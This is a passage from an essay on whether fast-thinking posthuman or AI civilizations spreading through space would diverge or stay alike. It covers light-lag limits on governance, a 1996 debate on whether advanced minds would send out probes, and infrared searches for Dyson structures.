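| Sun to Neptune | 4.2 hours | 174 days | 475 years |
| Sun to the nearest star | 4.2 years | 4,200 years | 4.2 million years |

European empires in the age of sail held together even though a reply from a distant colony could take a year. If posthumans' limit is also a year, as they experience it, minds running a thousand times faster than ours could govern everything out to slightly beyond Neptune. Minds running a million times faster than ours could govern only out to about 4.7 million kilometres, roughly twelve times the distance to the Moon.

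These figures exaggerate the danger of armed revolt, because moving matter between planets takes a long time however quickly the rebels think. But ideas and loyalties could change completely before the centre heard anything. Leitl expected the solar system alone to "breed new pockets of diversity in no time", and for fast minds this seems likely unless something besides messages keeps them alike. A singleton could also require everyone to think slowly, though anyone who secretly disobeyed would have an advantage.

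Shared goals could keep regions united without contact. A singleton could place a deputy with the same goals in every region and use error correction to keep those goals from changing. The deputies would learn different things and make different decisions, but none would have a reason to undermine the others. This might work even between galaxies that the expansion of the universe has moved too far apart to ever exchange signals again, since each deputy could still be confident of the others' goals without knowing what they had done.

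Keeping every region loyal is much harder than keeping most of them loyal. Suppose there are a million equal regions, each run by a deputy whose goals have a one-in-a-million chance of changing every million years. After a billion years, about a thousand regions would have changed. If each changed in its own way, there would be 1,001 sets of goals, but the effective number of sets at *q* = 2, which gives most weight to common types, would be only 1.002. The changed regions could stay rare if loyal neighbours had already claimed the surrounding matter and could defend it. At an open frontier, new goals that favoured faster expansion could become much more common.

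### Worlds as islands

Nick Nielsen, writing for Centauri Dreams, argues that humanity's descendants would diverge as they settled space. Biologists call this process adaptive radiation, in which related populations spread into different environments and evolve in different directions. Darwin's finches on the Galápagos are the classic example. Nielsen compares habitable worlds to islands, separated by space more sterile than any ocean on Earth. On worlds with low or high gravity, people who tolerated it well would have more children, and the crops and animals they brought would evolve alongside them.

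Technology would speed this up, because people could redesign their bodies instead of waiting for selection. Nielsen thinks civilizations on Earth have resembled one another partly because they shared a planet and its constraints. Once people can choose their bodies and surroundings, he expects history to branch repeatedly in what he calls the Great Voluntaristic Divergence.

A reader of his essay objected that the new species might compete until only one was left, as *Homo sapiens* is the only surviving human species. The reader allowed that time and space might keep the populations apart. That depends on how fast the settlers live. A rule of thumb in population genetics is that one migrant per generation is roughly enough to stop two populations from drifting apart. Settlers at neighbouring stars could send each other genetic designs by radio in a few years, well within a human generation.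 Interstellar distances might therefore isolate people less than islands isolate finches, provided the settlers wanted to keep exchanging designs. Machines that think a million times faster would be much more isolated than people, because they would experience millions of years between sending a message and receiving a reply.

Builders could also put the same rotating space station, with the same gravity and weather, around every star, so different worlds need not mean different habitats. People who can choose any body could all choose the same popular one. Nielsen's case is persuasive for minds and cultures that lose contact, but weaker for hardware, because settlers can manufacture it to a common design wherever they find the same elements.

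### Would they leave home?

In September 1996, Clemmensen suggested that advanced minds never leave their original star systems. If so, none of this variety would arise. He reasoned that a mind that had turned all the matter around its star into a computer would lose computing power by sending any of it away, and would see the benefit only after what felt like an enormous time. This could explain why nobody has seen such a mind.

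Hanson answered that patience is subject to evolution. While resources are growing quickly, minds that want quick returns do well. When a star system is full and growth stops, minds that value the distant future become more common, until colonizing other stars looks attractive. Clemmensen replied that he was assuming one mind per system, with no competing components inside it. But selection could still act between systems, because only minds that sent out colonists would leave descendants. Hanson accepted that evolution could make preferences alike, but thought it would favour the preferences Clemmensen didn't want.

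Clemmensen's explanation was that a very fast mind, perhaps one that had turned its matter into a neutron star, would find eight years unbearably long. Hanson saw no reason why the speed of hardware should determine how much a mind discounts the future. Whether a probe is worth sending can depend on small differences in the discount rate, which we cannot infer from the mind's processor. If a 10-kilogram probe travels at nearly the speed of light and secures planets with as much mass as those in our solar system, it gains about 2.7 × 10²⁶ times its own mass. If that benefit arrives after eight years, a mind running a million times faster than ours waits eight million subjective years for it. The mind breaks even if it discounts the future by about 0.0008% per subjective year. It should send the probe if its rate is 0.0005%, but not if its rate is 0.001%.

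Clemmensen also believed that a mind could use the probe's mass to compute whatever information the probe might bring back, long before it returned. Hanson pointed out that some information, such as the arrangement of rocks on an unvisited planet, can't be computed without the right inputs. Bostrom, in a message that Clemmensen quoted, doubted that this mattered much, because such minds might have no interest in distant rocks. His more serious objection to Clemmensen's view was that staying at home would be best only if losing a tiny amount of mass greatly reduced a mind's useful computing while gaining a whole star system hardly increased it. Since different minds would start with different amounts of mass, he found it hard to see why this should be true of all of them.

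Clemmensen then admitted that he didn't really believe his scenario. He thought the motives of such minds were incomprehensible to us, and had offered the scenario only as an example of a reason they might share. Leitl agreed with Hanson that expansion seemed logical, because a probe is so small that its owner would never miss the mass. Since nobody had observed any expansion, he concluded that either few civilizations get that far or they withdraw into some other kind of existence. He preferred the second explanation but gave no evidence for it.

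Hanson tried to explain why no civilization from any of the universe's star systems has visibly spread. He calculated that even if civilizations from only one system in ten cared to explore, a factor of 10²⁰ would remain unexplained. Saying that civilizations stay at home therefore has the same weakness as saying that they lie dormant, because even a few exceptions would undermine the explanation.

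Clemmensen, quoted in *Dark matter and ET* (Hanson, 2005), estimated that a colony four light-years away might require an asteroid's worth of computing material and provide no new information for at least eight years. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (Ivliev, 2026) proposes a probe of about 10 kilograms, roughly a hundred-billionth of the mass of an asteroid one kilometre across. At 1% of the speed of light, the probe would have 4.5 × 10¹³ joules of kinetic energy, which a square kilometre of solar collectors near the Earth's orbit would receive from the Sun in about nine hours. No one has built a probe this small that could start an industry, but the proposed mass makes Clemmensen's objection about lost mass look weak.

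Ivliev also disputes a 2026 proposal by Sergey Popov that rational AI might make large-scale expansion unattractive if the main motives for expanding are prestige and romance. He argues that civilizations would still have good reasons to spread backups and scientific instruments. He expects them to use small, quiet machines, which could make a galaxy full of posthumans look almost empty.

### Civilizations with separate origins

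In their 2005 paper on the search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI), *Galactic Gradients, Postbiological Evolution and the Apparent Failure of SETI*, Ćirković and Bradbury predicted both convergence and divergence among civilizations that arose independently.

Ćirković and Bradbury assumed that all civilizations obey the same physics and that most come to value information processing above almost everything else. Erasing bits takes less energy in colder places, so such civilizations would tend to move outward through the galaxy, where starlight is weaker, until building material became too scarce. They also expected postbiological evolution to produce at least as much diversity as biological evolution, and probably far more. The two predictions are compatible because one concerns where civilizations live and the other what they are like. They didn't think it mattered whether such civilizations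 are computers or have them.

Moving outward may bring little benefit. By their figures, starlight near the Sun carries slightly less than twice as much energy as the background radiation of the universe, and it fades by a factor of about 2.7 for every 10,000 light-years outward. A perfectly black object drifting between the stars near the Sun would then settle at about 3.5 K, and one twice as far from the galaxy's centre at about 2.8 K, where a joule would erase only about a quarter more bits. A working computer also warms itself, which reduces the benefit unless its radiators are enormous. A very patient civilization might still move for a 25% gain, but one that valued company, speed or raw materials could easily stay where it was.

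The prediction also depends on a shared motive. Ćirković and Bradbury took this motive from the historian Steven Dick, who proposed that cultures will improve intelligence wherever they can. In 1996 Hanson asked Clemmensen what process would make motives alike, and the same question applies here. Competition could be that process within one civilization, if better thinking helped its members survive. Civilizations that never met would each need to have gone through similar competition separately.

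### Looking for waste heat

Astronomers can test some of these ideas with telescopes. In 1960 the physicist Freeman Dyson suggested searching for civilizations that surround their stars with energy collectors. Such a structure would block visible starlight and give off the energy as infrared. In a search published in 2009, Richard Carrigan examined about 11,000 infrared spectra from the IRAS satellite and found only a few ambiguous candidates.

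Later searches covered far more stars. In 2024 Matías Suazo and colleagues reported a search of about five million stars within 1,000 light-years, using observations from the Gaia and WISE space telescopes and the ground-based 2MASS survey. Seven small red stars gave off more infrared than the team could easily explain. Tongtian Ren, Michael Garrett and Andrew Siemion then found radio sources close to three of the seven, and argued that dusty galaxies far behind the stars could account for the extra infrared in all seven. Their sharper radio images of one of these sources, published in 2025, showed the active core of a distant galaxy. Gabriella Contardo and David Hogg searched a similar number of mostly Sun-like stars and found 53 with unusual infrared light. Debris from colliding planets or their building blocks is a natural explanation for it.

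Astronomers have also looked for civilizations that use the light of whole galaxies. In 2015 Roger Griffith and colleagues reported on about 100,000 galaxies that looked large in WISE's images. None turned more than 85% of its starlight into infrared. About 50 might have turned more than half, but ordinary dust can do that too.

These searches would miss many kinds of advanced computer. A structure at 30 K emits most strongly at a wavelength of about 100 micrometres, but the longest wavelength WISE could detect well was around 22 micrometres. The searches would also miss small probes, sleeping civilizations and planet-sized computers that use very little power.

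Even a perfect search that found nothing would be hard to interpret, because nobody knows how many civilizations there are. Suppose the surveyed region contains 100 civilizations, and any technology they choose has a 10% chance of producing something visible. If each chooses independently, the chance of finding nothing is only 0.003%. If all 100 converge on the same technology, the chance is 90%, so an empty search would be strong evidence that they had converged on something hard to see. But if the region contains one civilization, the chance is 90% whether or not civilizations tend to converge, and if it contains none, the search is certain to find nothing. The absence of confirmed structures therefore favours neither convergence nor divergence.
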